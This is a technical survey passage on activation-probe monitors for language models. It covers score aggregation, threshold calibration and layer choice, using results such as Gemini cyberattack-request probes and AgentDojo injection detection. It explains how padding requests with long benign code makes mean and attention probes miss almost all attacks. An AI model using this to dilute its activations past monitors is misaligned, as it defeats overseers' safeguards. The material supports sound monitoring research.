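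Shortening a long text helps only if the shortened version keeps the evidence of the concept. When Chen and colleagues left only the unsafe passage visible, recall rose from 48% to 70%, but when they left the same amount of random filler visible instead, recall fell to 24%.

Longer texts can also contain more evidence. A longer answer, for example, has more room for false statements, which would increase k. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* tested hallucination detectors on answers limited to 256 and 1,024 tokens. With mean pooling, AUROC was higher at the longer limit for Llama 3.1 8B (0.85, up from 0.77) and Mistral Nemo 12B (0.73, up from 0.67), but slightly lower for Llama 3.3 70B (0.74, down from 0.75). Coordinate-wise max pooling beat mean pooling in all six cases. Its lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points for Mistral Nemo but stayed at about one point for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts and the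 share of false answers also differed between the two limits, so length may not explain these changes.

An older paper, *Why and when should you pool?* (2020), changed the padding more directly by adding irrelevant Wikipedia words to the texts. It used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. With the added words, a pooling rule called max-attention outperformed the other rules by a wider margin.

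Dilution also affects training, because under mean pooling each token's share of the update shrinks as the text grows. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* compares the squared size of the update under max and mean pooling, assuming that uninformative tokens contribute nothing. Max pooling's advantage grows at least in proportion to (n/k)².

### False alarms under max aggregation

Under max aggregation, harmless tokens do not lower the score of a concept token, but each of them is another chance of a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a token in a concept-free text reaches the threshold. The text escapes a false alarm only if all n tokens stay below the threshold, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ if the tokens are independent. The false positive rate is therefore

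1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each token independently has a probability p = 0.0001 of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a text is about 1% at 100 tokens, 10% at 1,000 and 63% at 10,000. At 100,000 tokens, a false alarm is almost certain.

### Why real tokens are not independent

Both derivations treat each token score as a separate random draw, although neighbouring tokens share context. Speech recognition has the same problem with frames, the short slices into which a system divides a recording. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) notes that a false alarm usually produces a peak several frames wide, which should count as one error. The noisy-or rule instead combines the frame probabilities yᵢ as if they were independent:

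G = 1 − (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)…(1 − yₙ)

Noisy-or is the false-alarm formula with a separate probability for each frame. In the paper's example, a false alarm seven frames wide has a training loss of about 15.5 under the maximum and at least 48 under noisy-or. Many tiny probabilities can also add up to a confident detection. A text of 10,000 tokens with yᵢ = 0.001 each gets a noisy-or score above 0.9999, although no single token is likely to contain the concept. The paper concludes that noisy-or suits only small bags.

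If false alarms come in runs of ten tokens, a text has about a tenth as many independent chances to produce one. The false positive rate at 10,000 tokens falls from 63% to about 10%, but still reaches 63% at 100,000 tokens. For mean aggregation, noise that is the same across each run of ten tokens lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √10 at every length, and the ratio still falls as 1/√n for a text of n tokens.

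The subject of a text can also shift all of its scores. He et al. found that probes for harmful intent confused discussions of strategy within a game with real plans to do harm. A long text about such a game may set off hundreds of false alarms, while a cookbook of the same length sets off none. Under max aggregation, those hundreds of false alarms flag only one text, so the share of flagged texts is lower than the formula predicts. Mean aggregation cannot remove a shift that affects every token. Both formulas therefore predict whether errors rise or fall with length, but not how large they are in real data.

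### Short training prompts and very long tests

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for both failures on a much larger scale. They trained probes to detect cyberattack requests on about 3,200 prompts and conversations, none of them long-context, then tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's context limit. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Each long prompt was built from an ordinary coding request. Gemini listed several GitHub repositories with related content, and the code from those with permissive licences was placed before or after the request. The long attacks were built in a similar way from harmful requests, which were placed at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Nearly all of an attack prompt is therefore ordinary code, and a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of it.

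All the probes read activations from halfway through the model. The *mean linear probe* uses mean aggregation. The *moving-average probe* uses the same trained vector but replaces the mean with the exponential moving average at test time. The *attention probe* and *MultiMax* pass every activation through a two-layer network with 100 units per layer, then use several heads. The *rolling attention probe* uses the same kind of network with ten heads, but computes each attention-weighted average over only ten tokens.

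For one head of the rolling attention probe, with token scores sⱼ and attention weights aⱼ, the sample score is

G = maxₜ (aₜ₋₉sₜ₋₉ + … + aₜsₜ) / (aₜ₋₉ + … + aₜ)

The table compares short and long prompts. Each probe kept one threshold, chosen on short prompts, and "false alarms" refers to ordinary requests.

| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
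|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

On short prompts, the five probes have broadly similar error rates. On long ones, the mean probe misses nearly every attack and has few false alarms, as expected from the fixed-threshold example. The moving-average and MultiMax probes catch nearly every long attack but flag far more ordinary requests than they do on short prompts. Small differences in the share of attacks missed are uncertain because only 436 long attacks remained after Kramár and colleagues removed those that overlapped with the training data. One percentage point is therefore at most about four prompts.

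The attention probe fails in the same direction as the mean. Kramár and colleagues write that attention "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but their results show the reverse, with no false alarms and 88% of attacks missed. Attention only delays dilution. Suppose that each of k relevant tokens gets R times the weight of an ordinary token. Their share of the total weight is

kR / (kR + n − k)

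Suppose a text has k = 5 relevant tokens, and each gets R = 148 times the attention weight of any other token, which corresponds to an attention score 5 points higher. Together, the relevant tokens get 89% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, 7% at 10,000 and 0.08% at 900,000. A ratio of 148 is enough for short texts, so training on them would do little to increase it. Chen and colleagues observed this kind of dilution in six safety classifiers. As texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the unsafe passage's share of attention, measured at the token where the classifier makes its decision, fell by a factor of 3 to 5.

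The moving-average probe's false-alarm rate grew much more slowly with length than independence would imply. Even if the short prompts had averaged 10,000 tokens, independence would raise a rate of 1.01% to about 60% at 900,000 tokens, but the measured rate was 13.55%. Adding more maxima had a larger effect. MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long ordinary requests, although results for this design varied widely between training runs.

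### Why windows fall between the two failures

If all k concept tokens fit into one window of a rolling mean over T tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio of that window is

km / (s√T)

This is the formula for the mean with T in place of n, so adding text outside the window does not lower the ratio. With k = 5, m = 3s and T = 10, the ratio is 4.7 at any text length. A false alarm on a single token adds only a tenth of its height to the window's mean, so it is less likely to push the window over the threshold. Longer texts still contain more windows, so false alarms become more common, but they start from a lower rate.

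The rolling attention probe missed 3.03% of attacks and had 1.23% false alarms, which fits this explanation. Its windows use attention weights rather than equal weights, so a single relevant token can dominate a window, and the equal-weight formula applies only approximately. Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and build on the best versions. The final design, which uses maxima and minima over the text, missed 4.76% of the long attacks and had 1.72% false alarms. The search used some long prompts to compare candidates, so this design was not developed on short texts alone.

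If the five concept tokens are far apart, no window contains more than one, and the ratio falls from 4.7 to 0.95. The ordinary mean does not depend on where the tokens are. Windows also slightly reduce accuracy on short texts. On public classification tasks where training and test texts came from the same source, the attention probe's median AUROC was less than one point higher than the rolling version's.

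### Training on long texts

Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on data that included long prompts. The share of attacks it missed in long prompts fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, with a false alarm rate of 1.17%, and its results on short prompts barely changed. An attention probe can therefore handle long texts, but it does not learn the weights it needs from short texts alone.

Training on long texts took 22 times as much compute. In a model as wide as Gemma 2 27B, the activations from a single layer for a text of 900,000 tokens would take up about 8 gigabytes. The full set of activations did not fit in the processors' memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to keep moving activations in and out during training. The rolling attention probe had a weighted error of 2.64% over all the test sets, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long texts. Changing the aggregation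 rule thus achieved most of the benefit without long training texts. The extra compute may be acceptable for a single final probe, but it is a greater obstacle when researchers compare many designs or train each one a hundred times from different starting values, as this study did.

### Thresholds that depend on length

Another option is to keep the same probe but choose a different threshold for each range of text lengths. For max aggregation, p, the chance that a single token falsely exceeds the threshold, must shrink as n grows. Keeping false alarms at 1% requires p to fall from about one in 10,000 at 100 tokens to one in a million at 10,000 tokens. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold rises only from 3.7 to 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and reaches 5.6 at 900,000 tokens. If extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution, the threshold has to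 rise faster.

The next table shows, for each text length, the share of concept-containing texts that each rule detects at a 1% false-alarm rate. It assumes independent, normally distributed noise and five adjacent concept tokens with m = 3s. The figures for rolling means are conservative because they treat overlapping windows as separate chances of a false alarm.

| Rule | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
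|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 1.5% |
| Maximum | 74% | 18% |
| Maximum of rolling means, T = 10 | 85% | 50% |

Choosing the threshold by length controls false alarms, but it can't recover evidence that the mean has diluted. With max aggregation, the number of texts missed depends on how high the concept tokens score. With m = 6s, the maximum detects nearly every text at both lengths, while the mean still detects only 2% at 10,000 tokens.

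Kramár and colleagues also report results on long prompts with a stricter threshold, which they chose by giving missed attacks less weight. They did not test thresholds that vary with length. With the stricter threshold, the moving-average probe's false alarms fell from 13.55% to 4.19%, while its missed attacks rose from 1.73% to 4.76%. MultiMax's false alarms fell from 7.76% to 3.33%, while its missed attacks rose from 0.4% to 3.90%. Part of the maximum's problem on long texts therefore comes from using a threshold that suits only short ones. Setting a separate threshold for long texts requires harmless long texts for validation, though not for training. The same sentence may then count as a detection in a short message but not in a long report.

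### Splitting the text

A detector can also split a long text into chunks, judge each one separately and flag the text if any chunk is positive. This is max aggregation over chunks. The concept makes up a larger share of the chunk it appears in than of the whole text, which reduces dilution, but false alarms accumulate as before. A text of 32,768 words has 64 chunks of 512 words. If each chunk has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the whole text has a 47% chance of being falsely flagged.

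In practice, splitting a text can help much more than it hurts. Chen and colleagues split texts into chunks of 64 to 512 words, choosing the chunk size separately for each text length. Without splitting, the average F1 of six classifiers fell from 83% at 256 words to 40% at 32,768. With splitting, it fell only from 85% to 79%. F1 also counts false alarms, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more texts. The two classifiers that already handled long texts well improved little or not at all. Splitting also increased the total amount of text processed.

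*Actuarial Applications of Natural Language Processing Using Transformers* (2022) used a classifier to find reports of bodily injury. The classifier could read only the first 512 tokens of a text, so it missed injuries mentioned later. Running it on slightly overlapping chunks and flagging any text with a positive chunk greatly reduced the misses. False alarms rose slightly because the classifier now read the whole text.

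Flagging a text when any chunk is positive suits concepts that count as present if they appear anywhere in the text. For a property of the whole text, such as politeness, averaging the chunk scores works better. Running the model on each chunk separately removes the earlier context from the activations. If a newspaper report names the speaker in its first paragraph and quotes the threat in its tenth, the activations for the chunk with the threat may no longer show that it is a quotation. A rolling window over token scores avoids this because the model has processed everything before the window. But it uses activations from positions far beyond those in short training texts, whereas separate chunks keep every position within the range of those texts.

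## Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold t flags more of the texts that contain the concept, but also more of the texts that don't. The best threshold depends on how common the concept is and how harmful each kind of error is, so it can differ widely even for the same scores.

### Thresholds for tokens and for texts

Under max aggregation, a text reaches the threshold t exactly when at least one of its tokens does. The threshold that best separates in-concept tokens from other tokens is usually too low for whole texts, because each additional token is another chance for a false alarm.

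*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) derives limits on the false alarm rate when an AI agent makes several attempts at a task and a probe checks each one. If each of n harmless attempts has a probability p of causing a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is between p and np. With p = 0.05 and n = 10, that range is 5% to 50%, and the probability is 40.1% if the attempts are independent. The same limits apply to a text of ten tokens. Testing the probe on more individual tokens cannot narrow the range, because the probability also depends on how often several false alarms occur in the same text.

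Under mean aggregation, a threshold chosen from individual token scores can be far too high. In the earlier example of a polite letter, politeness adds 0.3 to each of 200 token scores, which have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.6 would flag only 5% of ordinary tokens, but it would miss every polite letter, because the letters' mean scores lie around 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Choosing t from the sample scores avoids this problem for any aggregation rule.

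### Soft thresholds

*ACTIVATIONREASONING* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) detects concepts from SAE features and combines them with logical rules, for example inferring the Golden Gate Bridge from "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA". Each concept has its own threshold τ, which the system uses for both tokens and texts. The threshold is *soft*, meaning that the system keeps the amount by which a score exceeds τ instead of a yes or no.

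token evidence = max(sᵢ − τ, 0)

text evidence = max(G − τ, 0)

Here G is the mean token score by default. Scores below τ count as zero, while stronger and weaker scores above τ remain distinguishable. Helff and colleagues choose the τ with the highest *balanced accuracy* on labelled tokens, which is the average of the share of in-concept tokens that score at or above τ and the share of other tokens that score below it. If a person picks the SAE features and there are no labels, τ defaults to 0.

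Suppose τ = 1 and a text has one token that scores 5 and nine that score 0. The evidence at the high-scoring token is 4, but the mean score is 0.5, so the evidence for the whole text is 0. Fitting a second τ to the mean scores of labelled texts would avoid this. Helff and colleagues report that their system clearly outperforms the baselines on reasoning and safety tasks, but this result is for the whole system, not its thresholds.

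### Four procedures and four thresholds

The next example uses invented validation scores and max aggregation. Five texts contain the concept, each with four in-concept tokens.

| Text | In-concept token scores | Sample score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2, 1.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 4.6, 2.0, 0.8, 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3.9, 1.4, 0.9, −0.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 3.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.6, 1.2, 0.6, 0.0 | 2.6 |

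Ten texts without the concept have sample scores of 3.5, 2.9, 2.2, 1.9, 1.7, 1.6, 1.4, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 would detect just over half of the in-concept tokens but also flag all ten texts.

You can maximise F1 by trying every sample score in the validation set as a threshold and keeping the one with the highest F1. Here the best threshold is t = 2.6, which finds all five texts that contain the concept but also gives two false alarms. Goldberg and colleagues tune their max-aggregation detector this way.

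They also set thresholds from a quantile of the in-concept token scores, collected from all validation texts. They choose a share δ and set t so that only the top δ of these scores reach it. With δ = 10%, two of the 20 tokens must reach the threshold, so t = 4.6. This finds two of the five texts with no false alarms. In their experiments, a fixed δ of 10% beat the strongest competing method on seven of eight datasets and came close to the detector with tuned thresholds.

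The quantile of in-concept scores has two weaknesses. It is calculated without the texts that lack the concept, so t would still be 4.6 if half of those texts scored above 5. It also depends on how annotators mark the concept. If they marked longer stretches and added 20 low-scoring tokens, the top 10% would be four tokens instead of two, and t would fall to 3.1.

To keep the false positive rate at or below an acceptable limit α, we sort the sample scores of the texts without the concept and set t just above the highest score at which a threshold would allow too many false positives. With α = 10%, one of the ten texts may cause a false alarm, so we set t just above the second-highest score, 2.9, for example at 3.0. This threshold finds four of the five texts with the concept.

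To minimise a weighted cost, choose a weight for each kind of error and find the t with the lowest value of

(weight of misses × miss rate) + (weight of false alarms × false positive rate)

With weights of 5 for misses and 50 for false alarms, the best threshold in the table is t = 3.9. At that threshold, the detector misses two texts and has no false alarms, so the weighted error is 5 × 0.4 = 2. At t = 3.0, the weighted error is 5 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.1 = 6.

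| Procedure | Threshold | Texts found, of 5 | False alarms, of 10 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 2.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.83 |
| False positive rate of at most 10% | 3.0 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Weighted cost, 5 and 50 | 3.9 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% of in-concept tokens | 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |

The scores are the same in every row, so the procedures differ only in how they trade misses against false alarms.

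### The weights behind the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds of their cyberattack probes to minimize a weighted average of three error rates. The weights are 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on *hard negatives* (harmless prompts about cybersecurity) and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. These weights reflect their aim of flagging almost no ordinary prompts while tolerating an occasional false alarm on a harmless security question.

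They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. They also tried a fixed limit on the false positive rate, but found the metric confusing because it jumped whenever a probe crossed the limit. Their dataset overview lists only ordinary short prompts and short attacks for validation, so the weight of 2 affects the test error they report but not the choice of threshold.

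These weights apply to error rates, so they are not the costs of single errors. If a share π of all texts contains the concept, the expected cost per text is

π × (cost of a miss) × (miss rate) + (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × (false positive rate)

Weights of 5 and 50 imply that a missed attack is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 times as bad if one in 100,000 is. Anyone who uses these weights for another concept should first estimate how rare that concept is.

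### Rare concepts

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and one text in 1,000 contains the concept. Among 100,000 texts, 100 contain the concept, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 others. Its precision is therefore 90 / (90 + 999), or about 8%.

For recall r, false positive rate f and a share π of texts with the concept,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

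Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 9%. At 90% recall, the false positive rate must fall to 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct. When a concept is rare, the detector's usefulness therefore depends largely on the few highest-scoring texts that don't contain it.

The threshold that maximises F1 also depends on how common the concept is in the validation set. In the invented example, a third of the texts contain it. If there were ten times as many texts without the concept, with the same distribution of scores, F1 at t = 2.6 would fall from 0.83 to 0.33, and the best threshold would be 3.9.

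Wu and colleagues compare methods in AXBENCH on balanced data and on data with about 1% positives, choosing thresholds that maximise F1. When the concept is rare, supervised methods such as difference in means stay ahead and SAE features still perform poorly. F1 falls substantially for only two methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and linear artificial tomography (LAT), neither of which uses the labels to separate positive from negative texts. PCA takes the direction in which activations from positive texts vary most, and LAT does the same for differences between random pairs of activations.

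The balanced test probably understates how weak PCA and LAT are, because even a useless method can reach a fairly high F1 on balanced data if the threshold is low enough to flag everything. The gap between a weak detector and a strong one can therefore be much smaller on balanced data than in use.

### Two thresholds and a slower model

A detector can also leave uncertain cases to a more expensive method. Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a language model that reads the prompt and classifies it, using two thresholds t₁ < t₂:

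1. If the probe's score is at or below t₁, the prompt counts as harmless.
2. If the score is at or above t₂, the prompt counts as an attack.
3. If the score lies between t₁ and t₂, the language model decides.

This arrangement is called a *cascade*. A simple version places t₁ and t₂ at equal distances from a single threshold, but false alarms and misses are rarely equally harmful, so Kramár and colleagues choose the two thresholds separately. They rank the prompts by probe score and start by sending all of them to the language model. They then use the probe alone to classify more and more prompts at both ends of the ranking, each time extending the end that adds the least error per language-model call avoided. The error can fall when the probe correctly classifies a prompt that the language model misclassifies.

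Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the rolling attention probe alone. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. In one place Kramár and colleagues say the cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash, and in another they say about 3%. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the results come from a sweep of thresholds on the test data, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

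A second model can also raise the low precision in the base-rate example. Suppose it reads only the 1,089 flagged texts, confirms 95% of the correct alarms and rejects 90% of the false ones. About 86 correct and 100 false alarms remain, so precision rises from 8% to 46% while recall falls from 90% to about 86%. This assumes the second model does not share the probe's mistakes. Also sending it texts that score just below the alarm threshold could recover some of the texts the probe missed.

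### Guaranteeing a false positive rate

One false alarm among ten validation texts gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for the true false-alarm rate. Several recent papers therefore use *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that use ranks in a calibration set to give guarantees about new data.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to classifiers that detect phishing emails. The calibration set consists of n legitimate emails that played no part in training the classifier. For a new email x with score s(x), they compute

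p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

and flag the email if p(x) ≤ α. If the new email is legitimate and comes from the same source as the calibration emails, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The probability that it ranks high enough for a false alarm is therefore at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores. The value p(x) is not the probability that the email is legitimate.

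With the ten negative texts above and α = 10%, a text must score higher than all ten to be flagged, because if even one of them scores at least as high, p is at least 2/11, or 0.18. The threshold rises from 3.0 to just above 3.5, so the detector finds three texts instead of four. With α = 5%, the detector can't flag any text, because the smallest possible p is 1/11, or 0.09.

*Max-conformal* calibration applies the same idea to maximum scores. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses it for a probe on models that control robots. It calibrates on the highest score from each successful episode, so the guarantee covers a whole episode and not each step. A text detector with max aggregation would calibrate on the highest token score from each text without the concept.

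The conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too low. Gao instead requires 95% confidence that the threshold at hand respects the limit α. Suppose that the detector flags only texts that score above all m calibration negatives. Its false positive rate exceeds α only if none of the m scores came from the top α of the distribution, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)ᵐ. This must be no more than 0.05, so

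m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

A limit of 5% requires at least 59 independent negatives, 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. The 0.09% limit from the base-rate example requires more than 3,300. Each negative must be a separate text, because tokens from the same text, or several versions of it, are not independent.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a similar method, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which picks a threshold from the ranked scores of one class. The paper limits a fire alarm's miss rate instead of its false alarm rate. A concept detector could limit its miss rate in the same way, using the scores of texts that contain the concept.

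Bista and colleagues compared conformal thresholds with thresholds tuned on validation data for detecting phishing emails, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. For a fine-tuned BERT model, whose scores took 1,176 distinct values, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, prompted for a phishing probability, returned only 11 distinct values. Its false positive rate was 4.0% with the tuned threshold and 0.8% with the conformal one, but the conformal threshold lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, which returned ten distinct values, it lowered recall from 88.7% to 56.4%. Recalibrating the scores with temperature scaling or isotonic regression did not change either language model's decisions, because these methods cannot separate emails with the same score. A linear probe on activations has nearly continuous scores, so its thresholds will probably behave more like BERT's.

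Small changes in the false positive rate matter more when positives are rare. When 2% of emails were phishing, the conformal threshold for BERT raised precision from 71% to 78% and reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails.

Gao's tests on activation probes were less successful. One used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the text an agent's tools return. Probes used the activations of an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B to predict whether each of ten attempts would carry out the hidden instruction. A probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922, but with a threshold meant for 5% false alarms per case, it detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore calls the evidence insufficient.

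On a second agent benchmark, an activation probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent negatives. Even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29, so the procedure set no threshold. Results were better for high-stakes prompts, where a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text had an AUROC of 0.957. It found 64% of the positives at the threshold for 5% false alarms and 74% at the threshold for 10%. AUROC can be high in all of these cases because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use.

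### Few positives

Many concepts have plenty of negative texts but few positive ones. Setting a threshold by its false positive rate requires only negative texts, but estimating recall requires positive ones. If a detector finds 9 of 10 positive validation texts, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 56% to almost 100%. If it finds 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%.

A threshold t chosen to maximise F1 is also unstable. In the invented example, removing text 5 moves the best threshold from 2.6 to 3.1, and removing text 4 as well moves it to 3.9. A *bootstrap* measures this instability by sampling the texts with replacement to create many new validation sets of the same size, then choosing the threshold again on each one. If the thresholds vary widely, a fixed δ or a limit on false positives may be safer than maximising F1.

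### When the data change

If the share of texts that contain the concept changes and nothing else does, a threshold chosen to limit the false positive rate still meets that limit, but one chosen for F1 or expected loss may no longer be the best.

The guarantee on false positives weakens if new texts without the concept differ from those used for calibration. Bista and colleagues show that the limit rises from α to α + ε, where ε is the *total variation distance* between the calibration and new data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. With α = 1% and ε = 5%, the false positive rate could be as high as 6%. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds meant to give a 10% false positive rate gave 18.7% for an activation probe and 20.0% for a monitor that also used the visible text. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem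 with probes for Gemini when they applied thresholds from short prompts to long ones.

A change in the mix of topics alone can cause such a shift. The rolling attention probe flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless short prompts about cybersecurity. If the share of cybersecurity prompts grows from 1% to 20%, the overall rate rises from about 0.8% to 1.9% with the same probe and threshold. The average rate can stay within a set limit even when the rate for one group of users is much higher.

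The calibration texts can also be unrepresentative from the start. If they include only texts that an earlier detector cleared, they will lack the harmless texts that most resemble the concept. Their scores will then be too low, which makes the threshold too low. Any change to the model or the probe also changes the scores, so Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new scorer and recalibrating it on fresh negatives before deployment.

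After deployment, an operator can watch for some of these changes without labels by tracking the share of texts flagged. In the base-rate example, the detector flags 1.09% of all texts, which is close to its false positive rate of 1% because few texts contain the concept. If the share doubles, either the concept has become far more common or the threshold no longer suits the data, and the operator can find out which by labelling a small sample of the newly flagged texts.

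## Choosing the layer

A detector's threshold applies only to the layer it was chosen for, because the same token gets a different score at every layer. If a concept is hard to read from a layer's activations, no rule for aggregating the token scores will recover it.

### Why depth matters

A model first looks up a fixed vector for each token. In most recent models this vector depends only on the token, so "sick" starts out the same in "I feel sick" and "that trick was sick". With mean aggregation, a linear probe on these starting vectors is exactly a bag-of-words classifier. If token w has the starting vector e_w and occurs c_w times in a text of n tokens, then

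(1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ · v) = Σ_w (c_w/n)(e_w · v)

Each word has a fixed weight, e_w · v, and word order makes no difference.

Every layer then adds an update to the vector. Part of the update comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and the rest comes from a small network that processes each token separately. After a few layers, the activation at "sick" can reflect whether the sentence is about an illness or a skateboard trick.

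After the last layer, the model converts each activation into probabilities for the next token. Information that no longer helps with this prediction can fade in the late layers, though it doesn't have to, because each layer adds to the activation rather than replacing it. A formal tone affects which word comes next, so it should stay detectable through the last layer.

In the usual picture, early layers hold word identity, middle layers combine context and late layers prepare the next token. The claim about early layers follows from how the models are built, but the other two need evidence. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* repeats the common summary that lower layers capture syntax and higher ones meaning, but it relies partly on 2019 studies of BERT, an older model that reads in both directions and learns to fill in missing words. Those studies can't show what late layers do in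 a model that predicts the next token. Probe accuracy is also limited evidence, because it measures how well a concept can be read from a layer, not what the layer does with it.

### What the measurements show

Goldberg and colleagues measured how well in-concept tokens separate from other tokens at different depths. At each layer, they set a score threshold that only 2% of tokens from samples without the concept exceeded, then measured the share of in-concept tokens above it. A useless concept vector would give a share of about 2%. OpenSurfaces is a set of photographs labelled with materials such as wood and glass, and the tokens are image patches. On this dataset, the share rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle ones, peaking at an average of only about 40%. On text, it rose less and stayed lower.

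Detection followed a similar pattern. On images, F1 rose with depth, levelled off around the middle layers and fell slightly at the final layer. The curves were less regular on text, where some datasets had an early local peak, but F1 generally improved again in the middle and later layers.

There is also some causal evidence that attention separates the tokens. Goldberg and colleagues looked for attention heads that respond to a concept and write it back into the activations. These heads were most common in early-to-middle layers, where separation grows fastest. At the depth with the most of them, the researchers removed heads one by one and measured the gap between the highest-scoring tokens and typical ones. The gap shrank more when they started with the concept's own heads than when they removed heads in random order. This held for 80 of 83 concept-model pairs, and the three exceptions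 were all image concepts.

The best layer for a concept is less clear. For linear probes on Llama 3.2 11B Vision, most image concepts had their highest F1 at 78% to 90% of the model's depth. The best layers for text were more scattered, and some were much earlier. This is compatible with performance levelling off from the middle layers onward, because when many layers are almost equally good, small differences or noise can determine which scores highest. The best depths for text are also approximate, since the study tested only eight: 3%, 19%, 34%, 50%, 66%, 81%, 97% and 100%.

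McKenzie and colleagues found an earlier peak in Llama 3.3 70B, where their mean probe for high-stakes conversations was most accurate at layer 30 of 80 (38% of the depth). Accuracy fell slowly in later layers. They measured this by cross-validation on their synthetic training texts, so the best layer for real conversations could differ.

For PoolBench, Agarwal compared three layers in each of three models and chose the one with the highest average AUROC over 17 concepts. Layer numbers start at 0.

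| Model | Layers compared | Chosen layer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16, 24, 31 | 31 | Last layer |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14, 28, 41 | 28 | About two-thirds |
| Mistral 7B | 8, 16, 24 | 16 | About half |

The layer chosen for Llama 3.1 8B was its last, so concepts do not always become hard to read at the end of a model. This is possibly because several PoolBench concepts, such as academic tone and bureaucratic register, directly affect the next word. The contrast with Mistral 7B is weaker than it looks, because Mistral's last layer was not among the candidates. Gemma's last layer was a candidate, but layer 28 performed better.

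The evidence therefore supports avoiding the first few layers, but not generally preferring middle layers to later ones. The best depth varied with the model, the concept and the kind of data, and each study changed several of these at once.

### Fixed, shared and separate layers

The simplest procedure is to fix a layer near the middle in advance, as Kramár and colleagues did for their Gemini probes. Choosing the layer this way requires no labelled data, so the choice can't overfit. It also loses little performance if a broad range of middle layers work about equally well. However, it doesn't show whether the concept at hand is one for which a middle layer works poorly.

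A second procedure searches for one layer that works well on average across all concepts, as Agarwal does. Averaging over 17 concepts makes the comparison between layers less noisy, and a monitor for many concepts has to read only one layer. But detection will be worse for a concept that becomes readable at an unusual depth.

Goldberg and colleagues choose a separate layer for each concept and each aggregation rule. This can accommodate both concepts that are best detected in early layers and those best detected in late ones, but each choice relies on validation texts for a single concept, and a rare concept may have very few positives. Running many such detectors together also requires reading activations from several layers.

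The procedure matters even more when the aim is to compare aggregation rules. Suppose that two rules have these AUROCs at two layers:

| Rule | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Maximum | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The mean does best at layer 10, and if we use that layer for both rules, the mean beats the maximum by 0.04. The maximum does best at layer 20, and if we use that layer for both, the maximum beats the mean by 0.04. If each rule uses its own best layer, the maximum beats the mean by 0.02.

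Agarwal avoids this kind of circularity by selecting the layer with plain mean pooling, a simple baseline, before the ranking is known. Choosing the layer where the eventual winner does best would give that rule an advantage over the other 18. Selecting with mean pooling still favors mean pooling, which is itself one of the 19 rules, and may favor similar rules that share its best layer. In the example above, Agarwal's procedure would choose layer 10 and rank mean pooling first.

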